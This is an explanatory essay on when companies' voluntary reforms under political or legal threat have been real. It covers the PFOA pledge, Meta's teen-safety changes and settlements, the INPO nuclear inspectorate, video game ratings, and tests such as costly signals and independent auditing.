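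### PFOA: a pledge with a number

A later agreement on a single chemical worked better than Responsible Care. DuPont used PFOA, a substance that persists for years in water and human blood, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1999 a local farmer whose cattle were dying sued the company. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained internal documents through the lawsuit and in 2001 sent many of them to the EPA.

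The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004. It alleged, among other things, that the company had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and had not reported this as the law required. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting it had broken the law.

Six weeks later, the EPA invited eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to join a voluntary stewardship program. They agreed to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts in their products, by 95 percent from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work toward eliminating these chemicals by 2015. The timing suggests that the companies had reason to fear something worse, but the EPA proposed the program, so it was partly a regulator's substitute for a rule and partly a concession by industry.

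All eight companies reported that they had met the goals. Government blood surveys, a partial check on those reports, show that the average level of PFOA in Americans' blood fell by more than 70 percent between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018. Some of that decline came from 3M's decision in 2000, before the agreement, to stop making the chemical, but levels probably would not have fallen so far if the companies had kept releasing PFOA as before.

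The agreement had several advantages over the early Responsible Care codes. It named the chemicals, set a percentage and a deadline, and required yearly reports to a government agency that had just penalized one of the participants. Only eight companies took part, so a laggard would have been easy to spot. The companies could also switch to other chemicals and keep selling similar products, which made the promise cheaper to keep. DuPont's replacement, GenX, later turned up in North Carolina drinking water and raised health concerns of its own.

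The pledge covered future emissions. It did not require the companies to explain what they had known, or to find out what PFOA had done to people who had been drinking it for decades. The health research came from another lawsuit, which residents near the Parkersburg plant brought in 2001. In the settlement, DuPont agreed to fund a health study of the community, and about 69,000 people took part. By 2012 a panel of three independent scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney cancer and testicular cancer.

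## What happened to the changes social media companies made around hearings?

Economists could check the chemical industry's promises because the law made factories report the chemicals they released. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how social media affects its users, and the companies hold most of the relevant data. Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in 2021, has often announced changes that outsiders had trouble checking. Three sets of announcements came within a week of a congressional hearing or vote.

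| Event in Congress | What the company announced | Days before |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2018: Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testifies to the Senate | Limits on the data that apps can collect | 6 |
| | Support for a bill on political advertising | 4 |
| | A program to give election researchers data | 1 |
| September 30, 2021: Senate hearing on Instagram and children's mental health | A pause in building "Instagram Kids" | 3 |
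| September 18, 2024: House committee votes on child-safety bills | Teen Accounts on Instagram | 1 |

All three events went ahead as planned. The announcements came too late to head them off, but they could still have softened the questioning or weakened the case for a law.

### The three episodes

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC opened an investigation, and Zuckerberg agreed to testify. On April 4, Facebook announced nine changes, including closing a channel that apps could use to collect information about private events, in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018).

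Two days later Zuckerberg endorsed the Honest Ads Act, a bill to make online political advertising more transparent. Reuters called this "a concession to lawmakers" (Ingram and Volz, 2018). It was also a reversal. Two weeks earlier, congressional staff and transparency campaigners had said that Facebook was working against the same bill, according to *Facebook's Quiet Battle to Kill the First Transparency Law* (Timmons and Kozlowska, 2018). Zuckerberg also extended a plan to verify the identity and location of people buying election advertisements, so that it covered advertisements about other political issues.

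On April 9, Schrage and Ginsberg (2018) promised independent research on elections in *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media’s Impact*. Seven foundations would pay for the research, and outside scholars would set the agenda. The next day, Zuckerberg had many recent changes to describe to senators. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2018) told them that they would "rightfully have some hard questions" and that he would explain the steps Facebook was taking.

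In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and senators announced an investigation. Facebook had already faced criticism for planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. On September 27 Instagram's head wrote that building it was still "the right thing to do" but that the company would pause and consult parents and experts (Mosseri, *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools*, 2021). Senator Ed Markey replied that a pause was "insufficient" and that Facebook should abandon the project (PetaPixel, *Facebook is ‘Pausing’ Development of Instagram for Kids*, 2021).

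Instagram made a much larger change in 2024 with Teen Accounts. It began moving users under 18 into private accounts with limits on who could contact them and what they could see, and users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act that July, and a House committee was about to vote on it. In *Blackburn Statement on Instagram Child Safety Changes Ahead of House KOSA Markup* (2024), Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that "just like clockwork" the industry produced new voluntary guidelines whenever the bill advanced. Children and Screens, a research organization, reported that the committee still approved the bill the next day, after changing it substantially. The full House never voted on it that session. Michigan Public (2024) had already attributed the House's hesitation to concerns about free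 speech, so Teen Accounts probably did not cause it.

### Could the timing be a coincidence?

Meta can argue that a product change takes months to build, so its launch date may reflect an engineering schedule. Congress also discusses social media so often that some launches are bound to fall near a hearing.

This is a reasonable defense of Teen Accounts. The committee announced its vote only a day before the launch, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, and Meta could not have built the product in a day. House action had been likely since July, though, so Meta could have roughly planned around it. *Instagram's Protections for Teens Reinforce the Need for Safety-by-Design Regulation* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asked whether the sequence was a coincidence and answered, "Probably not." The defense is much weaker for the other episodes, because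 a company can endorse a bill or pause a project at any time.

A fair test requires knowing how often companies announce changes when no hearing is near. Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* provides a rough estimate. It lists 62 changes between January 2021 and October 2025, in 34 of the 58 months. A randomly chosen month therefore has a 59 percent chance of including an announcement, so an announcement in the same month as a hearing is very weak evidence that the two are connected.

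A match within a week is more informative. The list doesn't give exact dates, but the period had about 252 weeks. If Meta made a single announcement in each of the 34 months, 13 percent of weeks had one. If all 62 changes came in different weeks, 25 percent did. At those rates, 20 hearings and votes would produce about three to five matches by chance. A critic who collected only the matches could easily mistake them for a strategy.

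To avoid this, an observer should choose the hearings before looking at the announcements. Senior Meta executives testified at three Senate hearings on children's online safety during these years:

- **September 30, 2021.** Meta's list has no entry for the month, because pausing Instagram Kids did not add a tool.
- **December 8, 2021.** Instagram introduced reminders to take a break the day before Mosseri testified.
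- **January 31, 2024.** Meta announced stricter message settings for teenagers six days before Zuckerberg testified. The list has six entries for that January, more than for any other month.

Companies announced a listed change in the week before two of the three hearings. If announcements were timed at random, at least two of the hearings would follow one this closely between 5 and 15 percent of the time. That suggests deliberate timing, but three hearings are too few for a confident conclusion.

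A better study would use exact dates and include every relevant hearing and committee vote. It would also record when each one became public, since a company can't plan around an event it has not heard about. It would compare the weeks near these events with other weeks when Congress was in session, because companies and committees both avoid August and late December. It would also count major and minor changes separately, because Meta's list gives one entry each to Teen Accounts and a new way to pin comments.

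Even a clear pattern of companies making changes around hearings would not show whether the changes were useful, because a hearing can act as a deadline that makes a company finish something worthwhile.

### What became of the 2018 promises?

The data restrictions lasted, but they also shut out many researchers who had been studying Facebook through the same channels that app developers used. The media scholar Axel Bruns called this the "APIcalypse," after the application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which software requests data. In August 2021 Facebook also disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited its privacy obligations to the FTC, but an FTC official replied that those obligations did not require it to disable the accounts.

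The election-research program started slowly. By April 2019 a review process had selected about 60 researchers from 30 institutions, according to *Facebook joins research on social media impact on elections* (2019). That August the foundations threatened to withdraw because Facebook had not delivered the data it had promised. Facebook released a large dataset in February 2020, with statistical noise added to protect users' privacy. In September 2021 it admitted that the data had left out about half of its US users, which undermined work researchers had already done.

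A later collaboration, on the 2020 US election, produced several papers in leading journals, but its independent observer, the communication scholar Michael Wagner, called it "independence by permission" because Meta controlled the data and knew what it contained. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading. Its replacement was open to academic and nonprofit researchers but not to most newsrooms. The European Commission can fine platforms for withholding public data from researchers, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta had made access too burdensome.

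Facebook kept its advertising promise more fully. It opened a public archive of political advertisements in May 2018 and began verifying their buyers. Congress never passed the Honest Ads Act, so the company still decided for itself how transparent to be in the United States. When a stricter European law took effect in October 2025, Meta stopped selling political advertising in the European Union rather than comply, calling the requirements unworkable.

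The fact-checking program shows how a change in politics can undo a concession. In December 2016, Facebook began paying outside organizations to check posts, after critics blamed it for spreading false stories during the presidential election. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the program in the United States and let users add notes to posts instead. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Trump said Zuckerberg was "probably" responding to his threats.

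Zuckerberg may have meant what he said about bias, since he had expressed doubts about policing speech for years. But in 2023 a Republican-led House committee had also subpoenaed Meta while investigating whether the government pushed platforms to censor people. Ending the program could therefore have been a second concession, to politicians who wanted the opposite of what the first group had wanted.

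None of the 2018 promises stopped the FTC, which fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations in 2019.

### Do the teen safety tools work?

Meta appears to have kept Instagram Kids on hold, since its list of products for teenagers and families includes no such app up to October 2025. Whether children benefited is less clear. Mosseri had argued that children under 13 were already lying about their age to use the main app, and the pause did not stop them.

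The most thorough outside test of the tools that Meta did release came from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company. He had helped run an internal survey in which about one in eight Instagram users under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In September 2025 he published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research center based at New York University and Northeastern University, and several child-safety groups. Laura Edelson, one of the center's leaders, was among the researchers whose accounts Facebook had disabled in 2021.

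The team identified 53 safety tools that Instagram had announced and could test 47 of them. It created accounts for fictional teenagers and adults, then tried to do what each tool was supposed to prevent.

| Result | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as Meta described | 8 | 17% |
| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |

A filter for bullying messages failed to react to abusive phrases that Meta had used as examples when promoting it. A feature meant to steer teenagers away from repeated posts about self-harm never activated. But a setting that silenced notifications at night worked, as did the requirement that parents approve changes to a young teenager's settings.

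Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. It also said that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Outsiders would need Meta's own data to check this.

Critics of the company wrote the report, and its largest category combines broken tools with discontinued ones. Some of the discontinued tools may have survived under other names, since Meta says it has merged older features into newer ones. Still, the tests were simple enough for other people to repeat, and Reuters confirmed some of the failures. Even if a third of the tools in that category had only been renamed or merged into other features, 20 of the 47 would still have been ineffective or gone.

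Meta's timeline would not have shown any of this, because it records when a feature was announced but usually not what happened to it afterward.

### What leaks and lawsuits revealed

The 2021 documents came from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who copied them before she left. One internal slide said that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that girls with most other problems more often said Instagram helped or made no difference. This was a reasonable objection to the numbers, but Facebook had kept the results private while it planned a version of the app for younger children.

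The leak led to investigations with the power to compel evidence. State attorneys general began one in 2021, and 33 states sued Meta together in October 2023. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reported that, according to Washington's attorney general, court records showed the company had ignored its employees' concerns about image filters and notifications.

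Jurors in Los Angeles saw more evidence in 2026, in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11 and sued Meta and YouTube's owner, Google. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) described an internal Meta document which concluded that to "win big with teens," the company had to attract them as "tweens." Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. In 2021 Mosseri had described underage use as an industry-wide problem, without mentioning that the company measured how well it retained those users.

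The companies said no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness and pointed to abuse the woman had suffered at home. Jurors had to decide only whether the apps were a substantial factor in her problems. In March they awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 percent.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. In August the judge in that case added $567 million and ordered changes for users under 18, including a limit of 90 hours a month, warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. He set no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The combined $942 million was less than 2 percent of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion (Associated Press, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general hopes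 Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*).

*Lessons from New Mexico* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that judges should not be able to use public nuisance law to force design changes on services that carry speech.

### From voluntary tools to binding terms

A federal trial of claims by four other states opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. Béjar testified that Meta put profit ahead of safety. Zuckerberg was also due to appear, but Meta settled with nearly every state on August 26, before he did. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that the company would pay $17 billion over ten years. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

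The settlement indicates how far Meta's voluntary changes had fallen short of what it would accept under compulsion. The table draws on Meta's timeline and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Subject | Voluntary version | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | A reminder after 60 minutes | A two-hour limit that only a parent can lift |
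| Night | Muted notifications | No access to feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
| Counts of likes | An option to hide them, from 2021 | Hidden from users under 18 |
| Reports of harmful content | Easier ways to report | A reply to 90 percent of teenagers' reports within six hours |
| Outside checks | None required | An independent auditor who reports to the states |
| Claims about safety | Meta's own wording | A court order against misleading claims |

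The settlement also requires Meta to keep some of the protections it had introduced voluntarily, such as private accounts by default. Most of the terms last ten years, so the company can't drop them when politics changes, as it did with fact-checking. The limits on daily and nighttime use last only five years unless competitors adopt similar measures, according to Meta (2026). Meta will also withhold about $5.3 billion of the payment unless YouTube and TikTok adopt such limits and pay matching amounts. Teenagers can easily switch apps, so Meta can fairly argue that limits on one company would achieve little. It also has a commercial interest in its rivals facing the same costs.

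What the auditor checks will matter a great deal, since Responsible Care's audits of management systems had no detectable effect on emissions. The Virginia Attorney General says Meta's auditor and the states will regularly assess both whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work. Meta's announcement mentions only annual compliance reviews for five years. Meta also promises a research foundation with access to data from users who consent, which resembles its 2018 offer to election researchers.

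By settling, Meta avoided a verdict and the further evidence a full trial would have made public. In May, Meta and three other companies had also settled the first federal case brought by a school district. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, described that settlement as "running away" from a test case. Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and the next federal trial of a school district's case is due in January 2027.

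## When has reform under threat been real?

Meta accepted an independent auditor only to settle a lawsuit. The companies that run American nuclear power plants announced their own inspectorate three months after an accident, and video game publishers created a ratings board while the Senate was considering a federal one. Both industries acted under threat, and there is good evidence that both changed their conduct. The evidence that these concessions caused the change is stronger for games than for reactors.

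### An inspectorate run by the nuclear industry

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate. On June 28, while the commission was still working, four industry groups announced plans for a national institute to set "benchmarks for excellence," according to Mattson's *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives* (1979). Mattson was an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

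The industry still faced an inquiry, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the industry "must dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations." The commission wanted a new regulator to set strict standards, but it also wanted the industry to police standards of its own, and suggested that INPO might do this. It said such a program should include independent evaluations and a system for sharing lessons from every plant, so the companies had to meet expectations set by the commission.

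In a presentation at Stanford, INPO's former head, James Ellis, attributed its success to a shared crisis, a strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. Every company licensed to operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, so it has no free riders outside its membership.

### How the institute puts pressure on a plant

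After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how the system worked at the time:

1. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review their report. They also watched operators handle exercises in a simulator.
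2. INPO gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.
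4. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged lower premiums to plants with top grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would have risked losing its coverage. No company had ever left.

INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). It now alternates full reviews with visits by smaller teams, and monitors data from every plant in between. The insurer, which once had to read the grades at INPO's office, now gets copies of the reports. If a company does not respond to a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

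The system gets the attention of people who control budgets. A plant manager who wants money for repairs is much more likely to get it if the chief executive will otherwise have to explain a low grade to the heads of the other companies.

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric. Starting in December 1984, inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on duty. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the problems continued until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then criticized the company's restart plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, this episode in 1988 established INPO's authority in the industry. However, it came more than three years after the first warnings, and the government had ordered the shutdown.

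### What the safety record shows

The industry's record has improved greatly. By 2010, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams), and the industry had cut its rate of collective radiation accidents by a factor of six since the 1980s. INPO reported that at the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. But it also reported that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry was struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

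It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Since every operator joined, there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for chemical plants. The NRC also demanded changes after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. The Deepwater commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped."

Remarks by the NRC's executive director, Michael King, are some evidence that INPO added something. He said at a conference in March 2026 that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant declining before the NRC did, even though the plant was meeting every legal requirement (transcript in NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). King was sharing a stage with INPO's president and had reason to be polite, but he was also admitting that his own agency had been slower.

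Both organizations can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin layer of metal to hold back the cooling water. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, wrote that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. He also wrote that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspections because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. INPO launched special reviews of this kind of damage in 2003, after several leaks.

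### Secret reports and a retreating regulator

INPO does not publish its grades or its reports on individual plants. Members may not distribute the reports outside their companies, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. INPO says employees will speak frankly only if they trust it to keep what they say private and use it constructively. This is plausible, since a worker might admit a mistake to a visiting engineer but not to a plaintiff's lawyer. However, people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO inspects some plants rigorously enough and whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

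The NRC is supposed to make up for this secrecy. It has its own inspectors and can order a plant to close. INPO's policy is also to make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that a company does not report. But INPO's president, Robert Willard, said at the 2026 conference that "we weren't very transparent with our regulator 13 years ago," though he added that this had since improved.

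Critics have long worried that the NRC relies too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself."

In March 2026 the NRC reduced its oversight further by approving changes that it expects to cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent (NRC 2026). It cited the industry's sustained performance, better technology, a new law and an executive order from President Trump. Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. CNN's Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reported that the plan made more self-policing possible. In an earlier debate about replacing some NRC engineering inspections with plants' self-assessments, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that these inspections find hidden defects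 that the agency's other routine inspections may miss.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had joined INPO as a loaned executive in June 2024, according to Nuclear Newswire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. He told the conference that his time at INPO and at a utility gave him confidence in the changes. His experience may well have taught him which inspections were wasteful. But the industry earned its good record under an active regulator, and that record is now a reason for less oversight. INPO may be the first to know if safety declines, but the public will not see its reports.

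### Ratings for video games

In December 1993, US senators held a hearing on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Two months later Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings. The industry responded by setting up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which began rating games in September 1994. Lieberman's bill never became law.

The Entertainment Software Rating Board can fine publishers that hide content from it, and it can change a game's rating. In 2005, after players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, the board changed the game's rating from "Mature," which means a game may be suitable for people aged 17 and older, to adults-only. Large retailers stopped selling that version.

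A rating does little to keep a game from children if shops ignore it. In June 1999, soon after the Columbine school shooting, President Bill Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). As part of this work, the FTC began sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games.

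In the first survey, in 2000, 85 percent of the children who tried to buy Mature-rated games succeeded, although the board had been rating games for six years. In the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*, a retailers' representative recalled that everyone in the industry was "unpleasantly surprised." The table shows how the rate changed in later surveys, using the FTC's figures and, for 2007 and 2008, those in Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*.

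| Survey | Underage shoppers who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2007 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The choice of shops may explain part of the decline. In 2005, children succeeded 35 percent of the time at national sellers but 63 percent at regional and local ones. The 2012 survey covered only national and regional chains, and including small local shops might have raised its result. But even measured from the 2005 rate for national sellers alone, the success rate fell from 35 percent to 13 percent in seven years.

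The FTC also sent children to buy other products, which helps show whether shops had become stricter about age limits in general. In 2012, according to the FTC, 24 percent of the children could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, 30 percent an R-rated DVD and 47 percent a music CD with a warning about explicit content. Target refused to sell an M-rated game in all 37 attempts, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the children. A general policy of checking ages cannot explain such a large difference within one chain.

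One likely explanation is that game retailers faced additional checks. Most of the retailers in the survey belonged to a council run by the ratings board, which audited them with its own mystery shoppers twice a year, as the FTC (2009) told Congress. The FTC also published results for each large chain, so readers could see which ones performed poorly. Toys "R" Us stood out in the 2009 results for selling M-rated games to 44 percent of the children.

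The FTC's surveys measured only whether children could buy boxed games in shops. They did not cover downloads, games that parents bought for their children, or whether the board had rated each game correctly. The industry kept the part of its promise that the FTC measured, but there is no similar evidence about how many children played the games.

The surveys also helped the industry in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. The majority held that games are protected speech, and it cited the FTC's findings as evidence that the voluntary system was already doing much of what the state wanted.

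### Why these promises held

In both industries, someone other than the company making the promise checked the results, and a bad result had consequences. The FTC could not punish a shop for selling a game to a 14-year-old, but it could embarrass the shop in public. INPO embarrasses companies in private, and a bad grade can cost them money.

Each company also had reason to worry about the others. A single accident had halted the growth of nuclear power in the United States for three decades, and a scandal over one game could have revived the idea of federal ratings. Chemical companies had the same worry, but most stayed outside Responsible Care. INPO included every nuclear operator, and game publishers had little choice but to join the ratings system because the main console makers did not allow unrated games on their machines.

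INPO supplemented government regulation, since the NRC wrote binding rules and inspected the plants itself. The ratings board was created in place of a proposed regulator, and mainly had to fear that Congress would take up the issue again.

A skeptic could say that the nuclear and video game industries both promised reforms that would do little harm to their business. A serious accident can destroy a nuclear plant worth billions of dollars, so its owner has good reason to prevent one. Nuclear companies also had few sites, similar technology and little competition for customers, which made it easier to share information. *Changing Business as Usual* explains that oil companies differ on several of these points. Game shops lost little by turning children away, since a parent could still buy the game, and publishers could go on making violent games for adults. A tobacco company that turned away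 teenagers would have given up its future customers.

This objection is partly right, but the companies had most of these interests before they changed their behavior. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. He found that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself." Similarly, refusing children probably cost shops no more in 2000 than in 2012, yet the share of children who could buy the games did not fall below half until the FTC's fourth survey, in 2005.

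Another promise by electric utilities shows what can happen without such checks. After political opposition blocked regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste from power plants, the EPA stepped back and the utilities relied on a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants and was a member of INPO, so it was under close scrutiny for its nuclear plants and much less for its coal ash. But an ash spill also threatened its business far less than a nuclear accident, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of outside scrutiny from that of self-interest.

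## How can an observer tell reform from deflection?

The FTC spent 12 years sending children into shops before it could show how far game retailers had changed, and many of the tobacco companies' motives stayed hidden for decades. People deciding whether a new concession makes an inquiry unnecessary can't wait that long. Seven questions can help them judge sooner. Some can be answered on the day of the announcement and others take years, and the answer to any of them can mislead.

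### 1. Does the change address the conduct complained of?

An observer can judge a concession better by writing down the complaint before reading the company's announcement, using the critics' own lawsuits, testimony or proposed terms for an inquiry. Someone who reads the announcement first tends to accept the company's definition of the problem. The Australian banks' free cash withdrawals, for example, were unrelated to the scandals.

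A promise can match the complaint and still add nothing if the company was already doing what it promised. In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organizations in England pledged to improve public health. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, estimated that the deal had probably brought about 26 percent of the reported actions on food, 15 percent of those on physical activity, 11 percent on alcohol and 7 percent on health at work. Most of the others seemed to have been under way already. An observer can often detect this by comparing a pledge with the company's earlier annual reports.

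A company may also improve a figure that politicians watch instead of the one that affects people. In 1993, while the Clinton administration was planning health reform, many American drug companies promised to keep their price increases at or below inflation. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, examined the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs. In the six months to October 1993, just over half of all price changes were almost exactly 4.2 percent, which suggests that companies were following a common limit. Even over a full year, a 4.2 percent increase would have been slightly above inflation.

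The prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics were not usually public, and they showed much weaker signs of a limit. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that the companies may have cared mostly about appearances, or may have tried to hold down real prices and found it hard with so many products and buyers.

This test works only if people know what went wrong. Until the royal commission revealed that the Australian banks had been charging dead customers, nobody could have checked whether the banks' program dealt with the practice.

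### 2. Does it give outsiders information the firm cannot filter?

An observer can usually tell from a program's terms, which should show who selects the data, who may see it, and whether researchers need the company's approval to publish. American factories have to report even embarrassing chemical releases, while Facebook chose which data to give election researchers and left out about half of its US users.

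After a few years, a simpler check is whether the reported information has ever embarrassed the company. If ten years of reports contain no bad news, either the company has been unusually well run or someone is filtering the reports.

Large amounts of data can create a false impression of openness. The tobacco companies' research council paid for thousands of scientific publications, but they did not reveal what the companies privately acknowledged about smoking. Secrecy can have a good reason, such as encouraging frankness in INPO's inspections or protecting social media users' privacy. In such cases, an observer can check whether a regulator, or someone else independent of the industry, sees the full information.

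### 3. Is it costly and hard to reverse?

CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a *costly signal* as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. The idea comes from the study of how countries convince each other that they mean what they say. CSET lists four kinds of cost, and companies can incur all of them:

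- **Tied hands.** A chief executive makes a promise so publicly that breaking it would be humiliating.
- **Sunk costs.** A company scraps a profitable product and cannot get the money back.
- **Installment costs.** A company commits itself to paying for inspections every year.
- **Reducible costs.** A bank puts money into a compensation fund and gets back whatever its customers do not claim, so it recovers more if it has treated them well.

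*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) tested these mechanisms in experiments. Each could make a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The experiments measured what persuades people, and a liar can persuade them too.

A signal can separate sincere companies from insincere ones only if it costs the insincere ones more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth $20 million to each of two companies, one honest and one dishonest. Opening its records to inspectors would cost the honest company $5 million in staff time. It would cost the dishonest one $50 million, because the inspectors would find violations, so only the honest company would gain by doing it. A $10 million donation to charity would cost both companies the same, and both would gain by making it, so an observer couldn't use the donation to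 tell them apart.

Ending cash-machine fees was expensive for the Australian banks, but it cost a bank that had cheated its financial advice customers no more than it would have cost an honest one.

Reversibility is easier to check. Facebook ended its US fact-checking program with an announcement, while a company that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. But an inexpensive change can still be real reform, as the game shops' age checks were, and a sincere company may want to be able to reverse a new policy because it doesn't yet know whether the policy will work.

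### 4. Who checks, who pays the checker, and what follows a breach?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who pays auditors. The state requires certain polluting factories to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the factories choose and pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report working with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories.

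They randomly chose half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Each reading had a 20 percent chance of a check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

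Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80 percent less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

Before the experiment, a plant could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably skipping some of them. An observer can look for the same warning sign elsewhere by asking what an audit costs and how many days the auditor spends on site.

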